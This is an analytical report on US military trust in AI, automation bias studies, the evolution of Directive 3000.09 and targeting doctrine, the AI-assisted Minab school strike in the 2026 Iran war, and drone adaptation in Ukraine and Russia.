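Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in October 2023. Most of the next decade's generals and admirals will come from such classes.

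*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) gives the full report of an experiment on officers' trust in AI. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war in which the Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its accuracy, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports more than 800 ratings from nearly 100 officers who gave usable answers.

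| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between people and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Regulated internationally | 0.67 |
| Regulated by the United States | 0.66 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

These officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or fully manual operation, but even fully autonomous systems scored slightly above neutral. Trust in the deadliest technology was 0.31 points lower than in one that killed at most two civilians, a drop more than three times as large as the one for full autonomy. Purpose also mattered, and trust fell furthest below what autonomy or purpose alone would predict when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how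 good it is", but the averages suggest that most of the others considered results.

Telling officers which other countries had adopted the technology made no clear difference to their trust in it. The American public seems more easily influenced by what rivals do. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was building them. However, Gallup asked about developing the weapons, while Lushenko asked about trusting them.

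Lushenko's scenarios describe a technology that Army forces use in the field, for jobs such as strikes or relaying communications, so the results are better evidence about weapons and sensors than about software that advises a headquarters. Lushenko presents them as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, arguing that the attitudes probably carry over, and invites doubters to test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Randomly combining the scenarios' features also produced some implausible cases, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties.

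A separate experiment at the same colleges did vary the level of decision. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, compared four kinds of AI use with a baseline that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. Trust fell by 18.8 percent when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and by 10.5 percent when it aided strategy under human oversight. The officers most supported "minotaur warfare", in which machines direct people in battle, though they trusted it less than they supported it.

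Lushenko argues on a War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military*, that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their leaders describe AI as decisive. If so, military culture speeds up adoption in this case. Deference to superiors can lead officers to support a machine they privately doubt, though it can also protect an old way of fighting.

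Rank seems to matter too. In November 2023 Lushenko gave a version of the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. They trusted AI more than the war college officers did and accepted less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow studied cadets further in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), and Lushenko said on the podcast that training can lead cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare. Sparrow warned that people who grow up with a technology can become less critical of it than they should be. Because the cadets are younger, lower in rank and less experienced than the war college officers, these surveys can't establish which of the three explains the difference in attitudes.

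### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A trust rating does not show what an officer would do when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, can lead people to follow bad advice or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment, even when the machine has proved more reliable. Patriot crews in 2003 were prone to automation bias, while the crew of the *Vincennes* relied too little on their system.

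Kahn and colleagues measured both in an experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and was randomly right or wrong.

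For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used an identical 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They selected the 702 participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for background, were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but whether it was a person or a machine made little difference. These cadets showed no sign of a cultural objection to taking advice from software.

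The results for algorithm aversion look worse. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that rejecting good advice is much more common than accepting bad advice. The counts make this doubtful. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI should have advised them in about 520. The reported total is 516, so it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet already agreed. The AI was right in about 260 of these rounds, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. But cadets had scored 77 percent in practice, so most of them probably had the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The 44 percent figure is poor evidence that cadets distrust algorithms,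 and the similar rates for cadets and the public may hide a real difference.

The finding on automation bias is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. The public scored 52 percent when practicing the task, about what guessing would produce, and people who can't do a task have more reason to accept advice. The difference between the groups persisted when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores. But the cadets were all at an American academy and 72 percent male, while the comparison group came from nine countries, including China and Russia, and was 57 percent female. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology.

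The three researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better judgment, but say they can't prove it, because no researcher assigned some cadets to AI classes and others to none. One of them, Michael Horowitz, told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

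Serving officers may be more prone to automation bias than these cadets. Horowitz and Kahn found earlier that the bias is most common among people who know a little about AI and less common among those who know more. Many mid-career officers may know less about AI than a cadet who has just taken classes on it. Other research cited in the paper found that people make more such errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The aid at West Point was wrong about half the time. A targeting system that is nearly always right could make its users less alert. The experiment did not test this, or whether cadets would miss a threat that the machine failed to report.

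### Imaginary machines

The officers and cadets in the AI studies were judging systems they had never used in war. Lushenko notes that a survey can't reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis, and a cadet who misjudged a wing tip in an experiment caused no deaths. Cadets are also weak substitutes for commanders. They have not had to answer for a strike, and a commander usually decides with a staff, some of whom may already have accepted the software's suggestion. Commanders who used the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran could say more about trust under pressure, but none of these studies questioned them.

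Most of the answers also predate military use of language models. According to the contract list in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), Anthropic's Claude arrived on a classified US network in November 2024, and Scale AI's military version of Meta's Llama model dates from the same month. The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for AI agents followed in June and July 2025. War college officers who rated their trust in October 2023 were probably picturing drones and target-recognition software. The West Point experiment came later, but its aid only labeled an aircraft as friendly or hostile, whereas a language model can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that some kinds of explanation increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

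### Do users' attitudes delay doctrine?

Users' resistance looks too weak, and too dependent on the task, to explain years of delay in official doctrine. The best evidence of resistance is the distrust of drones in 2014 among the controllers who called in strikes, but by then that distrust had not prevented the services from acquiring thousands of drones and adopting a shared tactics manual for them. The war college officers wanted accuracy, human involvement and some regulation, which is close to what Directive 3000.09 already requires of autonomous weapons. They would probably not object much to a manual along those lines.

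Late doctrine may be partly a cause of officers' distrust of AI, as well as a result of it. Lushenko recommends that leaders clarify the doctrine for AI, including which units should use it and for what purpose, because this should increase trust. An officer who has no approved guidance on when to rely on a program has good reason to be wary of it.

Organizational culture could still delay doctrine in ways these surveys can't detect. Few of the respondents were writing manuals, setting budgets or sitting on promotion boards. A general may also praise AI in a questionnaire while protecting an older program. Officers may give the answers they think their superiors want, and the gap between support and trust makes this more plausible.

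If users' attitudes cause the delay, doctrine should come soonest for AI that collects intelligence and latest for machines that carry out strikes on their own, which the surveyed officers trusted least. An equally long delay for both would suggest that the cause is the drafting process or uncertainty about the technology. Researchers could test the cultural explanation more directly by giving Lushenko's scenarios to the doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth and the Army's specialist schools and comparing their answers with the dates of their manuals.

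## What official strategies and directives say about autonomy

Official texts show how long doctrine has lagged, and soldiers' attitudes seem too mild to explain a long delay. The United States has had a binding rule on autonomous weapons since 2012. Its texts on general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can apply to many kinds of work, like those behind chatbots, are newer and deal more with how fast to adopt it than with how to use it.

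| Text | Date | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, first edition | November 2012 | Design, testing and approval of weapons with autonomous functions | Software that is not part of a weapon |
| National Defense Strategy | January 2018 | Broad investment in autonomy and AI | Any rule on use |
| National Defense Strategy | October 2022 | Following commercial AI closely, and human control of nuclear decisions | Human control of other weapons |
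| Directive 3000.09, second edition | January 2023 | The same ground, with added rules for AI inside weapons | Software that is not part of a weapon |
| Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 | April 2025 | AI across the Air Force's work | Binding rules |
| AI strategy memorandum | January 2026 | Fast adoption and contract terms for suppliers | How closely people must check a model's output |
| National Defense Strategy | January 2026 | AI in the arms industry, and defense against drones | A policy on autonomous weapons |
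| Joint targeting doctrine | April 2026 | AI that starts actions while people monitor it | Unknown in full, because the text is not public |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Orders for new AI rules, including a third edition of the directive | How much human judgment the use of force requires |

### The senior review

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first edition of Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's stated purpose was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could cause "unintended engagements". These failures include human error, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. The directive is therefore mainly a safety rule, aimed at accidents like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and addresses the moral question of whether machines should kill only indirectly.

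The senior review takes place twice. The first time, before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They must be satisfied that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for new instructions. The program needs a preliminary legal opinion and a plan for realistic testing.

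In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials look at results instead of plans. They check the tests, the final legal review, and whether operators have adequate training and doctrine. The text published by the Department of Defense requires controls that make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, help that the crew of the *Vincennes* did not have. The relevant staff must also be able to audit the technology and its data.

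Four kinds of weapon skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets
- supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against incoming missiles and other equipment
- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones or uncrewed vessels against equipment, an exemption added in 2023
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment

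The two exemptions for supervised weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so a weapon that selected people as targets would need the review. Operators may still use semi-autonomous weapons against people they have selected.

Patriot, the automated system behind one of the best-known accidents of this type, seems to qualify for an exemption from senior review because it defends fixed sites under a crew's supervision. The directive's rules on testing, training and display design would still apply to it. The exemption is defensible, because a crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to select each one, and navies and armies had used such weapons for decades. But it also means that senior officials focus on the weapons with the shortest record and may never review older ones that have killed friendly aircrew.

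A weapon that has passed senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected operating environment change substantially. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so the program office that wants to install a software update has a lot of influence over whether senior officials review it.

### Why the 2023 revision changed little

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, signed the second edition, which took effect on 25 January 2023. Its main organizational addition was a working group to help prepare the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The new edition also tied weapons that use AI to the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020.

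Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz, whose office oversaw the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said that one aim was to make the wording clear to people inside and outside the Pentagon. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), also described the core as unchanged. That description is fair, since the second edition kept the categories, the phrase about human judgment and the two-stage review.

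Garamone gives three reasons for the update: advances in technology, a reorganized department and a changed security environment. The department also faced an administrative deadline, because the first edition, which officials had amended only slightly in 2017, was due to expire ten years after its signature unless someone reissued it. The second edition appeared two months after that date. Technology may have influenced the content, but the deadline seems to have determined the timing, as the drafting-cycle explanation of doctrinal lag would predict.

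The revision of the directive was nearly done when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the new edition covers AI only as a part of weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific testing protocols for it. That is right for a language model that ranks targets at a headquarters but too strong for AI inside a drone, because the directive's testing rules apply to a weapon whatever software it runs.

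Officials have sometimes described Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, found only one commitment to a human in the loop in all US defense strategy and policy, and it concerns nuclear weapons. Legislators who relied on the official's statement would think a general rule already existed and might see less need to write one.

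### Three defense strategies

That one commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the department published in the same volume as that year's National Defense Strategy. Unsurprisingly, none of the last three defense strategies explains how to use an autonomous weapon. They differ more in how they use the terms "autonomous", "unmanned" and "artificial intelligence", and in the actions they call for on each.

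The public summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy lists AI and autonomy among the technologies that will help the United States win future wars. It includes "advanced autonomous systems" as a separate entry among the capabilities to modernize and promises broad investment in military uses of autonomy, AI and machine learning. It barely mentions drones as such. The summary also warns that modernization requires changes in how forces organize and fight as well as new hardware. It therefore recognizes the risk of doctrinal lag, but it does not assign anyone to deal with it.

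By 2022 the department no longer expected to lead in AI and autonomy. The strategy describes "trusted artificial intelligence and autonomy" as a field in which companies are ahead and the military should be a "fast-follower". The department also promises to integrate its work on data, software and AI. The strategy mostly uses "uncrewed" rather than "unmanned", so counting only the older word would wrongly suggest that drones had dropped out of American strategy.

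The 2026 strategy uses the word "unmanned" again, mostly to describe a threat, and the department promises a renewed effort to defend the country against unmanned aircraft. It mentions AI mainly as an example of technology that should help the arms industry produce more. It does not set out a policy on autonomous weapons.

Word counts from the three strategies are poor evidence that doctrine lags behind autonomous capabilities. The space a subject gets in a defense strategy depends on the administration's themes, which in 2026 were homeland defense and the burden borne by allies, and on what other documents already cover. On their own, the three strategies suggest that Pentagon leaders were losing interest in autonomy just as armies were using more of it, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a separate AI strategy two weeks before the 2026 defense strategy came out.

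### Two texts about AI itself

Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, covers AI and its risks across the service's work rather than in one weapon or program. The Air Force issued it within about five months of Anthropic's Claude arriving on a classified US network in November 2024. But the military had been using narrower AI for years by then, and the note ranks below approved doctrine.

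Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 calls on the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force, as NOTUS reported, and aims to give military users the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth accepted that some models would not behave exactly as intended, but judged moving too slowly to be the greater risk. The memorandum also created a board that can waive internal requirements that no statute imposes, including some on testing.

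Hegseth also instructed the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which means a company may not forbid uses that the law allows. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In the memorandum, responsible use of AI largely means use within the law.

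Directive 3000.09 stayed in force, so an AI model inside a weapon still had to meet its requirements. For models that draft plans or suggest targets, though, the memorandum set a deadline for delivery but no matching one for guidance. The Joint Staff allows 300 days to revise a publication, so on a 30-day delivery schedule a headquarters could receive several generations of a model while officers were still revising the manual for the first.

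### The unpublished targeting doctrine

On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon had also approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine governs how all the services choose targets, match weapons to them and judge the results. The department had not announced or released the new edition, so the public version is still the 2018 edition.

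Under the existing rules, a person starts each action. The new edition of the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" to speed up operations, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's website that quotes the text. By Wondrasek's account, the doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, but gives no ethical guidelines for handling these dilemmas.

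What the sentence permits depends largely on the meaning of "actions". Wondrasek takes the sentence to end the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a Beninese newspaper's summary of Bloomberg's report, describes a narrower change, in which AI could start certain steps of the targeting process under a person's supervision. Targeting is a cycle of six phases, and only one of them includes firing. A program would be initiating an action if it noticed a suspicious truck and sent a second drone to look at it, opened a file on a new target, or launched a missile.

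The narrower reading of the new doctrine is more likely. A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. Doctrine alone also can't authorize an autonomous weapon, because the directive would still require senior review of any machine that chose and attacked targets, unless an exemption or waiver applied. But even the narrower reading leaves much to worry about, because the directive barely covers software that finds and proposes targets, which is where the new doctrine seems to give AI more initiative. An officer monitoring that software may see only the targets it proposes, not the ones it passes over.

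The military's Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, began supporting operations in late 2017. If the April edition is the first joint doctrine to cover AI in targeting, doctrine lagged by a little over eight years. The lag could be shorter, because earlier guidance may also be secret. But if the official's description is accurate and the military was not already using AI that initiates actions, at least for strikes, doctrine came before the use of such AI, as it did with AirLand Battle.

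Nobody outside could have known this in May 2026. Anyone measuring the lag from public texts that month would have found a targeting manual almost eight years old and concluded that nothing had replaced it. Secrecy therefore explains the apparent lag in at least one confirmed case. Here the public texts misled even careful readers for less than three months, because a reporter obtained the documents.

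Wondrasek notes that the Pentagon approved the revised doctrine, which includes material on reducing civilian harm, some weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed 120 children. Amoussou reports that a Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg the revision came out of several years of work and drew on lessons from different operations. If that account is right, most of the text predates the strike, though officials could have added passages late.

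### The order for a third edition

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the next revision of Directive 3000.09, the weapons directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which instructs the defense and intelligence agencies on AI, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update. It also requires the department to review the directive every year after that.

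The memorandum's instructions on the content of the update take up part of one sentence. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and keeps it within the chain of command and existing lines of authority. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, and "human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

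The difference in wording could matter. A commander who authorizes a drone to pick its own targets has kept the chain of command intact, because a responsible officer gave the order. But that officer may not have exercised enough judgment over each use of force, which is what the 2012 and 2023 editions require. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to the supervision described in the targeting doctrine than to an operator choosing each target. The third edition might still keep the old phrase, since the memorandum does not forbid it.

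The order of the deadlines is odd. Standard methods for testing AI systems in national security were due within 120 days, on 3 October, a month after the directive that would depend on them. A classified annex and a government-wide policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, were due on the same day as the directive. Once this guidance is out, agencies must revise all their other AI policies to match, but the first round has no deadline. Meanwhile, the memorandum revoked President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance with immediate effect.

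A week after the order, Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces (Gallego, 2026). He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week.

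Horowitz was less worried about the revision, trusting the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders do have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that may hit their own side, but that does not guarantee that anyone acts on a bad test result. The Army had seen Patriot's classification errors in tests before 2003 and still sent the system to war. Horowitz thought Congress could make more difference by legally requiring human decisions on the use of force.

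It is unclear from public sources whether Hegseth met the deadline. No third edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and five days after the deadline Wondrasek still described the rewrite as ordered rather than done. If the update exists, its changes are unknown.

The department was working on the subject. In November Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones, then had to release a corrected version (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for the planned command.

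The silence is more likely due to a late update than to a restricted one. The department published the first edition within about a week and the second on the day it took effect, and contractors can't easily comply with a weapons rule they haven't seen. But a few months earlier the department had withheld a new targeting doctrine from the public, so a restricted edition is possible. Until a newer edition becomes public, outsiders can hold the department only to the 2023 text.

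### Intervals and the speed of AI

The second edition of Directive 3000.09 came ten years and two months after the first, and the order for a third came three years and four months after the second. A yearly review of the directive, if it happens, would shorten the intervals further. The targeting doctrine went about seven and a half years between its 2018 and 2026 editions.

AI is changing faster than any of these schedules. The research nonprofit METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete with about 50% success, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 4.3 months since 2023. The table applies both rates to the official schedules.

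| Schedule | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100-day change to a joint publication | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 300-day revision of a joint publication | 2.7 times | 4.9 times |
| Yearly review of Directive 3000.09 | 3.3 times | 7 times |
| Second edition of the directive to the order for a third | over 50 times | over 600 times |

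Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a new AI policy would be out of date six months later. Horowitz replied, in effect, that the 2023 edition was drafted to adapt to new technology.

Both can be right, because some parts of the directive go out of date faster than others. Its categories depend on who selects the target, which a better model does not change. A rule that three senior officials must approve a weapon that selects its own targets made sense in 2012 and still does. The METR figures also overstate the change in weapons, because they describe large models working on software in data centers, and a small drone lacks the power and chips to run such a model.

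The parts of Directive 3000.09 that rest on assumptions about what software does go out of date quickly. The directive assumes that a weapon's software is a distinct product that testers can examine under realistic conditions, and that it then stays much the same until somebody decides to change it. A general-purpose model used for targeting does not fit most of those assumptions, because it can do jobs that nobody tested and its supplier may replace it within months. Updating the directive more often would not help much with such models, because it excludes software that is not part of a weapon, and each new edition will keep that exclusion unless its drafters remove it.

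## Evidence from current wars, rival powers and US reforms

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American targeting staffs relied on the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-enabled platform for fusing intelligence and managing targets. Directive 3000.09 does not cover that kind of software. Ukraine and Russia have adapted to new technology under far greater pressure, China has written about AI warfare without fighting such a war, and NATO has had to get 32 governments to agree. The Pentagon has also tried several reforms since 2023 to speed up its use of drones. These current cases test the theories more fairly than the historical ones because nobody yet knows how they will end.

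### Maven in the Iran war

Maven, which Palantir supplies, relied for most of its history on computer vision, software that identifies objects such as vehicles in images. It added frontier language models only recently. According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's Claude works with Maven and other programs to point intelligence officers to places of interest but does not create targets directly.

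*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, cites figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to the official, staffs once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, computer vision raised that to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. The older process would have taken more than four months to handle that many, so the software probably made the pace possible. But the agency has a stake in Maven's reputation, and "processing" a target could mean anything from opening a file to completing every check.

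People still have to check the targets. If a proper check takes an officer four hours, a headquarters would need almost 1,700 officers on twelve-hour shifts to check 5,000 targets a day, which is unrealistic. At 340 a day it would need about 115, which a large command could find. The campaign's average pace was therefore slow enough for careful checks, although the pace in the first days may have been much higher.

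### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke to reporters. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen wrote that within a week of the strike, the first stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible.

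The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had since divided it from the military area, and that it had a playground and sports markings, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting on the inquiry. An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A letter from Democratic senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports that analysts reviewed the site several more times but nobody updated the database.

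Cohen reported that databases flagged the intelligence on potential Iranian targets as badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the attack.

Accounts of AI's part in the mistake have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was unlikely to be new technology and more likely to be human error. By September, Bloomberg's sources listed heavy reliance on AI among the inquiry's findings, along with the outdated record, the wrong classification of the site and compressed timelines. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The headline gives the opinion of David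 Petraeus, a retired general, rather than a finding.

Both accounts could be true. A program that reads a database listing a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility will tend to recommend the school as a target, and an officer who trusts the database will tend to approve it. The inquiry most needs to establish whether Maven also had recent images showing the playground. If it did, the software missed something that human analysts had seen; otherwise, it only passed on an old database error faster.

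### The doctrine in force that day

The strike came weeks before the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine, so the 2018 edition, which predates Claude and all similar models, was still in force. No public joint text specified how far targeting officers should rely on a language model's suggestions or how long they should spend checking them.

The lag was short by historical standards. If the new edition, approved in April, covers language models, doctrine came 17 months after Claude reached a classified network and about three months after its first reported use in an operation, the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Army can take 17 months or longer to write one manual.

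But the rules that mattered most at Minab already existed. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He said that outdated imagery was common in operations and that a targeting officer should treat the first image of a site as a starting point. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes a related legal argument, that the use of old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If these accounts are right, commanders did not follow existing doctrine that required them to check their intelligence. A new chapter on AI would have helped only if it had stopped the software from offering a target whose record was years old.

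The Pentagon had also withdrawn guidance that might have helped. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program, which began in 2022, called for planners to map the presence of civilians in real time before an attack. The administration ended the program in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Measures of doctrinal lag miss such cases because they record when guidance first appears, not whether it remains in force.

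Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that doctrine tends to adapt to whatever forces have fielded, so rules become harder to impose once a system is in use. AirLand Battle is a counterexample, because the doctrine came before some of its equipment. Minab fits the argument better. After the strike, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Although the mistake had been partly attributed to heavy reliance on AI, using AI for verification could work, because software is good at detecting that a record is seven years old. It would not have helped with commanders who ignored such warnings.

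A single command can rewrite its procedures in weeks, but the rest of the force learns only if it hears what went wrong. Cohen's sources said Central Command "locked down" the interviews with the people involved, so that only a handful of officers could see them. By early July nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed assessment that normally follows an important strike. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. The inquiry's first report reached Central Command in April, and in October Hegseth's advisers reportedly told staff that it would stay closed until after the midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It does not seem to have come out by early December. The military therefore collected information that doctrine writers need but restricted access to it.

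### Ukraine and Russia

In Ukraine, combat experience reaches the people who can use it within days. Engineers work close to the units that fly their drones and send out software updates under fire. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) calls this a wartime adoption system rather than a way of buying weapons. The government program Brave1 moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, and charities raise money for specific battlefield needs.

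Steckler reports that Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. Testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that bad equipment was not much of a worry: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude makes sense for a cheap drone with a human pilot, which does little harm when it fails, but it would be reckless for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

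The defense analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that Ukraine's senior commanders at first resisted small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera, and later resisted drones guided by fiber-optic cable, because both seemed low-tech. Units at the front wanted both kinds, and going without them meant losing more ground. This fits Grissom's account of change from below better than Posen's, because the pressure came more from soldiers than from ministers. The threat of defeat still mattered, because it made the soldiers' demands hard to refuse.

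The lessons then went into training. Ukraine has more than thirty drone training centers and trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The first Ukrainian and Russian drone manuals are hard to date, so the doctrinal lag is hard to measure. But if doctrine is, as Holley defined it, what an army officially approves to be taught, a syllabus that 50,000 people follow in a year serves much the same purpose.

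Russia has also learned quickly, with different methods. The company that makes the Lancet, a loitering munition costing $30,000 to $35,000, takes complaints directly from operators and responds within weeks, without formal certification. Open-source trackers had counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed that 77.7 percent hit their targets. Both figures should be treated with caution, because Russia has reason to exaggerate and units seldom publish video of a miss. Ruzic also writes that Russia absorbs lessons into doctrine while Western forces are still debating requirements, but the upgrades the article describes are to antennas, warheads and video links. They are good evidence that Russia improves its equipment quickly, but weaker evidence that it updates its doctrine quickly.

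The separate drone forces are a cleaner test of how rivals copy each other. Ukraine created its Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024. Russia's defense minister proposed an equivalent branch that December, and by November 2025 Russian officers said it existed. Russia therefore took about 21 months to match a change it could observe every day at the front. Zisk's theory predicts this kind of reaction. Both countries also gave drone specialists the promotion route that Rosen's theory calls for.

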